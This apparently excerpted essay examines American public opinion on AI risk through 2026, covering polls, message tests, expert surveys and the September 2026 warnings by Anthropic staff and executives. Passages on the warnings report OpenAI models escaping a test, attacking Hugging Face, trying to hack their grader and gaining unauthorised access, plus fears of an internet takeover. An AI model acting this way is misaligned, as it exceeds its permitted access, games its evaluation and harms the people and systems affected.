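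Party cues therefore seem to explain some of the split, although worry about AI is not yet a firm part of party identity. That could change, because Democrats are making anxiety about AI a campaign theme, according to *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026).

A partisan split over AI risk would make warnings less effective, because many people would judge them by who gave them. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) may show an early sign of such a split. Its first round of tests included the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Yet participants supported all six safety policies tested, whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so a partisan split over the danger need not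 lead to one over regulation.

### Worried, but about other things first

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name, in their own words, the country's most important problem. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that no more than 1% named the advance of computers and technology in any month from April to September 2026. Saad (2026) found in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that voters' top priorities before the November elections were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran.

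This question understates concern about AI. A person who considers AI the third most serious problem may never mention it, and someone who fears losing their job to AI may answer "unemployment". Even so, it is striking that 73% were concerned about human survival in a year when almost nobody named AI as the main problem.

People also expect AI to harm workers in general more than they expect it to harm them personally. McClain and Park found that 71% of adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. But *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that only 27% of workers feared technology would make their own job obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. The questions cover different groups and periods, and both groups could be right, since most workers could keep their jobs even if the total number fell.

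Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talk of extinction does not move people to act. They give three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They note that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite years of prominent warnings, while searches about regulating AI rose in August 2025 after news reports linked chatbots to suicides.

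Trippenbach and colleagues then tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling, so they saw each message about three times on average. This method forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call everything important.

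Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by messages about children, and messages about extinction did worst. Extinction ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The test is good evidence that extinction is a less persuasive theme than jobs, at least in these messages. It is weaker evidence that extinction messages don't work, because a message can rank last and still persuade people. Participants chose between sentences on a screen, and nobody checked whether they later signed a petition or wrote to a politician. Three messages per theme is also a small sample, and one badly received sentence about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. The experiment did not test any of the three psychological explanations.

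The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they are open about wanting to mobilise the public. They accept that AI could cause extinction, so they had no obvious motive to find that this message fails. But their results support the kind of campaign they recommend.

An issue that voters rank low can quickly become important to them. In a discussion for the magazine The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make voters care more about AI. Lakshya Jain compared this to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it in 2022.

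### How easily people change their answers

Many people have not yet formed a view on basic questions about AI. In March, 46% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) said they did not know enough to judge whether the people leading AI development represented their interests, down from 54% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share who said these leaders did not represent them rose from 37% to 47%, while the share who felt represented stayed at 5%. Almost everyone who formed a view during that year seems to have formed a negative one.

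*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how much one evening could change people's estimates of the risk. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterwards.

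Before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and the median estimate among the 89 who completed both surveys rose from 50% to 70%.

The size of that shift partly reflects the design of the survey. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers counted each answer as the middle of its range. If the median rose from 50%, it had to jump to at least 70%, the middle of the next range. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

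Newcomers changed the most. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

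The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so it was already far more worried than the general public. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the arguments, from answering the same question twice, or from wanting to agree with a speaker in the room. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure may have played a part, though the survey was anonymous. They did not ask again weeks later, so the change may have faded. The fall among experts came from only two people.

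Good arguments should change people's minds, so a large change in newcomers' estimates is not necessarily a sign of bias. But it does suggest that many people's estimates depend on whom they heard most recently.

Estimates of AI risk can also go down. The FrameWorks Institute advises campaigners on communication, and its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that it is not conscious. In interviews and focus groups, this seemed to reassure people who had feared that AI might take over. The institute wants the public to think less about takeover and more about bias and regulation.

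The reassurance was not very logical. A computer virus has no awareness either and can still do enormous damage. Most arguments that people could lose control of AI concern what a system can do and what goals it pursues, and do not require it to feel anything. The definition apparently calmed people without answering the argument that had worried them, just as a vivid picture can frighten people without making the danger more likely.

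### Experts disagree with the public and with one another

In 2024 Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions. It found the experts mainly through AI conference programmes.

| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| Expect fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
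| Worry more that regulation will not go far enough than that it will go too far | 56% | 58% |

The experts were much more optimistic than the public, but just as worried about weak regulation. The 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual review of the field, highlighted the same survey's gap between the 73% of experts and the 23% of the public who expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. Those answers are now two years old, and experts may have changed their minds as AI has improved.

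People can be optimistic about AI in general and still fear a catastrophe. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Kestin and Soares, 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 5% and the average was 16.2%.

The gap between the median of 5% and the mean of 16.2% shows how much the researchers disagreed. Half of them gave 5% or less, so that half averaged at most 5%. For the overall mean to be 16.2%, the other half must have averaged at least 27.4% (2 × 16.2% − 5%), which is more than five times as high.

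Wording also affected the researchers' answers. Another group estimated the chance of the same outcome from one cause, a human failure to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, higher than the median for the outcome from any cause, even though an outcome cannot be more likely to happen in one way than to happen at all. The two groups were different people, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the answers were inconsistent across the field.

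This leaves no agreed standard for judging whether the public is wrong. Someone who accepts the researchers' median estimate of 5% has good reason to be very concerned, because few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. But some researchers put the risk near zero, and anyone who agrees with them could fairly call the same concern an over-reaction. Averaging the estimates doesn't settle the disagreement, since the mean is three times the median.

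The true risk may also be far from the middle of the researchers' estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that knowing the technical difficulties could push researchers' estimates up, while people who think AI is very dangerous may be less likely to choose a career building it. Being skilled at building AI systems also doesn't make someone skilled at forecasting their effects on society.

Researchers can identify some mistakes without knowing the true risk. If people worry less about losing control of AI after hearing only that it is not conscious, or change their estimate of the danger only because their party changed its position, they are responding to something that is not evidence about the danger. One way to find such errors is to ask similar people the same question in different ways, as Rottenstreich and Hsee did with electric shocks. The errors can make people too worried or not worried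 enough, and researchers cannot tell which from a single poll.

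## What happened when AI researchers' warnings became front-page news in September 2026?

The median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe. That figure had been public for more than two years, but most people had probably never heard of it. In September 2026, a researcher at one company put the chance of extinction above 10%, and the estimate made international news within a day. Within a week, the heads of the leading AI companies had called for slower development, and President Donald Trump had called the danger a hoax.

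### Seven days in September

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. He was 27 and had spent three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. X counts views, so the number of readers was probably smaller.

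In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the competitive pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

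Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), replied within a day that Coxon was right. He wrote that people at the company really did believe AI could kill everyone, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

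Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined in on Saturday 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code. The models had worked together on attacks nobody had asked for and tried to hack the program grading them. They did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of AI agents could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

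Amodei wanted companies to slow the growth of AI's abilities without halting it. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they develop AI, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators this access without waiting for its rivals.

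Berkowitz (2026) records the next nine hours in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12.30, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, agreed at seven in the evening. Altman had also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Berkowitz describes Musk's support as a shock, although Musk had signed an open letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause.

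At first, Trump accepted that AI needed some regulation but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). That was on Sunday. On Monday he called an AI takeover a "hoax" and efforts to limit the technology a "SICK conspiracy", as reported in The Daily News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' claims 'conspiracy' against AI, data centers* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

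Trump's tone later softened. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, and by 9 November one headline read *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

The White House's actions changed more steadily than its language. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which it announced in the same month as the "hoax" posts. Amodei adds that the White House later issued an Accord on Super Intelligence recommending measures similar to the outside evaluators he had proposed. He has an interest in presenting his plan as a success, but a government that believed the whole danger was invented would have little reason to do either.

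### How a personal estimate became a headline

Officials in 1976 made the swine flu warning stronger each time they passed it on. News reports changed Hubinger's estimate less, but they dropped some of its qualifications. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* left the ten-year limit out of its headline. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, included the time limit but changed "more than 10%" to 10%. Amodei's forecast changed similarly. He had worried about what AI could be capable of in six to twelve months, and Berkowitz reported a possible takeover of the internet in as little as six months.

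According to Maxwell's summary, Hubinger considered the current risk low, and the 10% applied if companies did not develop proper safeguards. The headlines omitted both details. A risk of just over 10% spread evenly over a decade would be about 1% a year. If today's risk is low, most of the danger must come later, from more capable systems.

The condition about safeguards could matter even more. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% without proper safeguards and close to zero with them, and companies have a 50% chance of developing them in time. The overall risk is then 0.5 × 10%, or about 5%. Hubinger's post, as Stanciuc quotes it, doesn't include this condition, so he seems to have meant that the overall risk was above 10%. News readers could not easily have known which claim he was making.

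In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Gold (2026) objects to publishing such numbers at all. He argues that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science assume it is an expert estimate. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold also praises an essay by the engineer Bryan Cantrill, who considers it irresponsible for technologists to spread this kind of fear.

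Gold is right that the figure sounds better founded than it is. But withholding a number also has drawbacks, as the 1976 swine flu warning showed. Hubinger could have reduced the problem by giving a range and explaining its basis, though posts on X leave little room for that.

A single percentage can also make the danger seem fixed. In his second essay, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". He thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI and how governments oversee them. On that view, a useful estimate would give separate figures for different choices, such as the risk if companies continue as they are and the risk if they slow down.

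### Why did this warning spread?

In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had already signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction to pandemics and nuclear war, but their companies did not then call for a slowdown. Hubinger's estimate was also not unusually high. It was above the median in the 2023 survey but below the average of 16.2%, although that survey set no ten-year limit and included outcomes short of extinction.

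Kasperson and colleagues had suggested that a resignation on grounds of conscience can alarm the public. But Anthropic and OpenAI had both lost researchers over safety before, so a resignation alone does not explain the reaction. This time, a colleague who still worked at the company and was responsible for solving the problem agreed in public that it was unsolved. Four days later, his chief executive asked for a slowdown, and rivals who rarely agreed with one another supported him.

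The number was also easy to repeat. "More than 10%" was short enough for a headline and concerned a period that most readers expected to live through. Unlike an average from a survey of thousands of researchers, it came from a named person describing his own work.

News of AI hacking made the warning less abstract. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of tests and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. When campaigners tested messages about AI in 2025, those about extinction did worst, perhaps because people could not connect them to current events. By September 2026, people could connect such warnings to the break-ins. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that worry about uncontrollable AI had been growing for weeks before Amodei's essay. Yet the break-ins alone had not led company heads to call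 for a slowdown.

AI was also succeeding at mathematics. In July, two Chinese companies announced perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. These scores may have made it easier to believe Coxon's claim that AI would soon "revolutionize any field overnight". The most famous mathematical results came in October and November, too late to have started the alarm.

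Politics also helped. Amodei's essay came out 52 days before the midterm elections, when data centres were already unpopular. According to Berkowitz, legislators had suddenly realised they could win votes by cracking down on AI.

Most of these things had happened separately before without causing such alarm, so the combination probably mattered. The Kaspersons and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about other hazards in their 2003 review of research on social amplification. But we can't tell from a single episode how much each cause contributed. Researchers could learn more from an experiment that used the same warning but varied who gave it and whether it included a number. Engagious came close to this in August when it tested an argument that cited company heads.

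### What the polls can and cannot show

The Quinnipiac University Poll of 30 September is the most useful measure of opinion after the warnings, because one of its questions had been asked before.

| Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll | Share |
|---|---|
| Think it important that the country sets guardrails for AI | 91% |
| Support independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slow development | 86% |
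| Have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% |
| Are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives | 53% |
| Worry more about people using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents doing so | 52% |

The share expecting more harm than good had been 55% in March. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a rise of 11 points since April 2025, which puts the earlier figure at 44%. Over the same eleven months, the share expecting AI to reduce jobs rose from 56% to 70%, according to Quinnipiac's trend tables. Americans therefore became much more pessimistic about AI in the year before the September warnings, but their view of its effect on their daily lives did not worsen in the weeks afterward.

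The polls could have missed a small change, because two polls of 1,000 people each can easily differ by about four points by chance. The question was also about "day-to-day lives", and somebody who had just become afraid of extinction might still find AI useful for writing emails. The survival question would be a better test, but Quinnipiac published no earlier result beside it, and YouGov's version from March did not mention AI by name. The 73% is therefore the share of people who were concerned after the warnings, and it is unclear how many of them became concerned because of the warnings.

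On policy, most people wanted something close to what Amodei had proposed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people and wanted to slow its development, not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted companies to slow down. Amodei probably did not persuade them of this, since a month earlier participants in the Engagious tests had supported all six safety policies they were offered.

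Trump's posts did not convince most Republicans that all was well. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. Interviews began ten days after the "hoax" posts. In the poll, 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too quickly, and only 31% of all adults approved of Trump's handling of it. Large majorities in both parties also wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Trump may still have reassured some Republicans, but only a comparison with answers to the same question from early September could show this.

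These polls all date from the first few weeks, so they cannot show whether the alarm lasted. Political attention clearly lasted, since Amodei was still proposing legislation in late November, this time with required risk assessments and speed limits on AI that improves itself. But executives and officials can keep working on a problem long after the public has stopped thinking about it, as pandemic planners do. Even in September, almost nobody in Gallup's monthly poll named technology as the country's most important problem, though some of those interviews may have taken place before Coxon resigned.

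### Did the warners have something to sell?

Many critics thought the warnings served the people who gave them. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, had blamed alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". As the warnings spread, Sacks and his fellow podcasters suggested they were a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) linked to the elections and to competition from free AI models. On the evening of Amodei's essay, Sacks challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means an industry shaping the rules to suit itself, for instance by demanding safety checks that small rivals cannot afford.

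Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them into bankruptcy. He meant this as grounds for suspicion, but it is hard to reconcile with Sacks's theory, because companies would not profit from rules that ruined them. Large firms do sometimes ask for regulation that helps them. In 2009 the cigarette maker Philip Morris supported a law giving the US Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco, and its competitors called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

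Critics also said the warnings were a form of advertising. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and so advertises its power. A company that says its product might destroy the world also implies that it is extraordinarily capable, which could appeal to investors. The timing encouraged this suspicion, because Anthropic was about to go public and filed to do so on 26 October. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was talking of a $30 trillion market for its products.

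The suspicion matters because a warning is weak evidence if the speaker would have given it anyway. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's systems are dangerous, and that the company would issue a warning nine times in ten if they were. If it would also do so eight times in ten when they were safe, because warnings are good publicity, then hearing one raises the listener's estimate only to about 11%:

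(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.11

If it would warn only one time in ten when its systems were safe, the estimate rises to 50%. Much of the argument about motives is about how often it would warn when its systems were safe.

Warnings are more informative when the people giving them stand to lose by it, and several facts suggest this was true in September. RTL Today reports that the growing alarm sent stocks falling. OpenAI postponed its share offering, though it may have had other reasons for waiting. Coxon was leaving the industry and said his fears were not a "marketing stunt", although former employees often still own shares. Amodei, however, promises in his essay that coordinated slowing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so he did not expect Anthropic to lose its position by slowing down.

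Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. He does not think the question of sincerity settles much, because his main complaint is that companies should not be in charge of policing themselves, even if every word of the essay is honest.

Amodei answers that Anthropic has warned the public about risks and argued for regulation for years, even when this led people to accuse it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. By November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. This partly meets Sacks's challenge, since the company acted before any law required it to. But evaluators mostly check what a company is doing, which does not by itself slow it down. The better test of Amodei's sincerity will be whether Anthropic delays a profitable model when evaluators find a problem.

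The accusation of criti-hype is also weaker when the evidence does not depend on the companies' word. AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, investigated the attack. Even without Anthropic's forecasts, the incident shows that current systems can cause harm their makers did not intend. The argument that AI could cause human extinction also relies on judgements about how fast AI will improve and how well people will control it, and readers have to decide how far to trust the forecasters on those questions.

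Trump compared the warnings to those about climate change, which he also calls a hoax, and others saw them as the latest in a long series of false alarms about technology. Amodei tries to separate his own warning from earlier ones by arguing that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful ones. Studying them would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. This reasonably explains why he did not call for a slowdown sooner, but people who did call for one in 2023 may feel that he is agreeing with them three years late.

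It is too early to call the September warnings false alarms. Hubinger's forecast covers the decade ending in 2036. If humanity is alive and well then, that should count only slightly against his forecast, because he thought survival was more likely than not. Amodei's fear about the internet has a much earlier date, between March and September 2027. It will still be hard to score, because he predicted what AI agents could be capable of, and they might have the ability without using it. Evaluators could make the forecast testable by agreeing beforehand on what a group of agents would have to do in a closed network to count as capable.

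### Distrusted messengers, widespread concern

In a Quinnipiac poll, only 3% of Americans said they had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and another 21% said they had some. If people judged warnings only by who gave them, warnings from these leaders should have alarmed few people.

Yet 73% were concerned about human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the industry's leaders. At least 47% of Americans (73 + 74 − 100) must therefore share the fear those leaders expressed while having little or no trust in them.

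People may have believed the warning because it seemed to go against the speakers' interests. Someone who distrusts a car maker's boast about safety can reasonably believe its admission that the brakes fail. Distrust may also add to the fear, since people worry more about a dangerous technology when they distrust those who control it. Or the concern may come from films, hacking stories and use of the products, and have little to do with company leaders. Quinnipiac asked about trust in general, so its results cannot separate these explanations.

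Most people cannot check whether a company has made its systems safe, and 74% would have little reason to believe its leaders if they announced that the danger had passed. Because of this low trust, the public might stay alarmed after the evidence had improved. People could also dismiss a later, more urgent warning as another sales pitch. Independent evaluators would help in both cases, provided that people trust them more than they trust the companies.

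### Does fear of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics object even to sincere talk of extinction. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that such talk distracts from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and the spread of false information. If that is right, the September alarm could have made people overreact to a speculative danger and underreact to existing ones.

In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe make people less worried about AI's immediate harms. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate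 harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

The distraction objection resembles an older idea in psychology, the "finite pool of worry", which holds that people can only worry so much, so more concern about one danger leaves less for others. Elke Weber has described a study in which Argentine farmers who became more worried about the climate became less worried about politics, although the political risks had not changed. But in a later study, Darrick Evensen and colleagues questioned 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that the pandemic had reduced their concern about climate change.

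People's attention may be more limited than their capacity to worry. Matthew Sisco and colleagues (2023) found that people who worried more about Covid-19 also tended to worry more about climate change, yet discussion of climate change on Twitter fell as discussion of the virus grew.

The September polls fit the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi. Three weeks into the alarm, Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people misusing AI, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers, and about as many wanted it to keep AI under human control. Without earlier answers to the same questions, nobody can rule out that the warnings drew some attention away from present concerns, but those concerns had plainly not disappeared.

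The objection is stronger when it concerns journalists and legislators, whom Hoes and Gilardi did not study. Newspapers have limited space, and a congressional committee that uses its only hearing of the month to discuss superintelligence has to postpone one on chatbots and children. Some measures would address both present harms and future risks, since an evaluator inside a company could look for biased decisions as well as escaped agents. Other measures would compete for funding, and money that regulators spent on preventing a takeover would not be available for checking hiring software. Researchers could measure the effect by counting articles and hearings on present harms before and after 8 September, much as Bryce and colleagues did for the pandemic.

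## Why might people miss real signs of danger from AI?

The alarm about AI in September 2026 began with a resignation, although AI models had broken out of tests and attacked real computers weeks earlier. An event can be good evidence of danger and still attract little concern. Nobody yet knows for certain which recent events were warning signs of an AI catastrophe, but research on other hazards describes several ways people overlook such signs, and each may also apply to AI.

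### Old warnings, misremembered

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program it had trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word in a text. Given an opening line, GPT-2 could continue for a page or more. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, its writing was reasonable only about half the time. OpenAI withheld the full version and released a much smaller one.

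OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains why the company withheld the full version of GPT-2. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse and spam. The company called the decision an experiment, admitted it was not sure the decision was right, and expected that some other researchers could build the same thing. The phrase "too dangerous to release", which people now associate with GPT-2, does not appear in the announcement but resembles The Guardian's headline about it.

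OpenAI released larger versions of its language model GPT-2 in stages and published the full one in November 2019. By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though its research partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI added that misuse would become more likely as such models became more reliable.

The warning was a false alarm for GPT-2, but it has held up better as a forecast about this kind of program. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped groups in Russia, China, Iran and Israel from using its newer models for covert propaganda, although few people had seen the results. The precaution also did little harm, since it delayed an unreliable program by nine months. Some critics at the time objected mainly to the publicity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought that hinting at dangers without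 backing them up carried its own risks. Oren Etzioni, who ran a rival research institute, told MIT Technology Review that he questioned whether "all the fanfare was warranted".

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wrote that AI able to compete with humans could pose profound risks, and asked whether people should risk losing control of civilisation. In May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Neither text gave a date or a probability for any disaster, so neither can yet count as a false alarm. Some individuals were far more confident. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine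 Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in Time in March 2023 that if anyone built superhuman AI under anything like current conditions, everyone would most likely die.

Critics have since remembered these warnings as more definite than they were. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) links to news of the extinction statement as an example of people claiming that unimaginable risks were "imminent", then writes that none of it has come to pass. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) doubts the newer warnings partly because, according to the article's introduction, most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong.

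The same thing happened with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but offered it only to selected organisations, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. About two months later, Anthropic put Mythos on general sale with added safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus summed up the routine as "Scare, hype, release. And repeat", and pointed out that three of Anthropic's founders had helped write the GPT-2 announcement.

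Marcus is right that such warnings bring a company attention, and he notes that Anthropic's valuation rose afterwards. But the evidence in the two cases differs. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that Mythos found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. In a test on browser flaws, it produced 181 working attacks, compared with two from the previous model. Anthropic had said from the start that it planned to release the model more widely once it had better safeguards, so the release was not an admission that the warning had been false.

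When warnings fail, confident ones lose more credibility than cautious ones, so people who exaggerate earlier forecasts make the forecasters' record look worse than it is. This gives them a reason to ignore the evidence for the next warning. The wider public shows little sign of having done this, since Pew found Americans just as concerned about AI in 2026 as in 2023. Jones believes constant hyperbole weakens people's sense of the real risks, but nobody has measured whether it does.

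### Waiting for someone else to react

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. After a few minutes the researchers began pumping white smoke through a vent in the wall and waited up to six minutes for someone to report it.

| Who was in the room | Reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 students (75%) |
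| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students (10%) |
| Three students | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

If students in groups of three had each been as likely to report the smoke as students on their own, about 98% of groups would have reported it (1 − 0.25³). Instead, in most groups the students coughed, waved the smoke away and kept writing. Those who didn't report it later told the researchers they had taken it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested "truth gas". Latané and Darley thought each student had tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, and had then mistaken the others' calm for evidence of safety.

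The experiment was small, but later ones mostly had similar results. Barleben and O'Mahony's *Bystander Effect* describes a 1981 review in which people were more likely to help when alone in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of people helped when alone, compared with fewer than 53% in groups. Many of these experiments involved a stranger in trouble, so they also measured people's willingness to leave a job to someone else. The presence of others does not always discourage action. In one study, women who watched footage of a man attacking a woman said they would be more likely to step in if other women were present.

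Yudkowsky, in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), applied the smoke experiment to AI that could match people at any intellectual task. He thought a fire alarm was weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, and he could not remember one that had signalled a real fire. He argued that alarms are useful mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard them, so people can leave without looking foolish. He predicted that no advance in AI would have this effect, because people would always be able to argue about what it meant.

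Yudkowsky argued that even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. At a conference, he asked a panel of eminent researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one suggested scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.

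That forecast was correct. GPT-2's 70.7% was still a record in February 2019, but by the end of the year other systems had reached about 90%, close to the human score. Anyone who had planned to start worrying when AI solved these puzzles would have gone from seeing little cause for concern to seeing them solved in only a few months.

Grace (2021) doubts that fire alarms work this way even for fires. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by unconcerned actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was ringing. Grace thinks concern usually grows in steps. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another gets up to look, and a few people risk embarrassment, which makes it easier for the rest to act. Scientists came to worry about the ozone layer and genetic engineering in roughly this way, without a single event that convinced everybody. Grace accepts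 that fear of looking scared makes people too slow to act, but doesn't think it stops them from acting altogether.

The September alarm better fits Grace's description, in which concern grows in steps. One person resigned and a colleague publicly agreed, and within days the heads of rival companies were saying things that might have embarrassed them a year earlier. But Yudkowsky was right that the argument would continue however strong the signs seemed to those who were worried, since the president called the danger a hoax. It is still unclear from this episode whether concern that grows in steps can grow fast enough.

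Embarrassment is only part of the reason people at AI companies keep working. As Jacob Coxon said when he resigned, they also expect a rival to carry on if they stop, whereas the students in the smoke-filled room had no competitors. An alarm that everyone heard would remove the embarrassment but not the competition.

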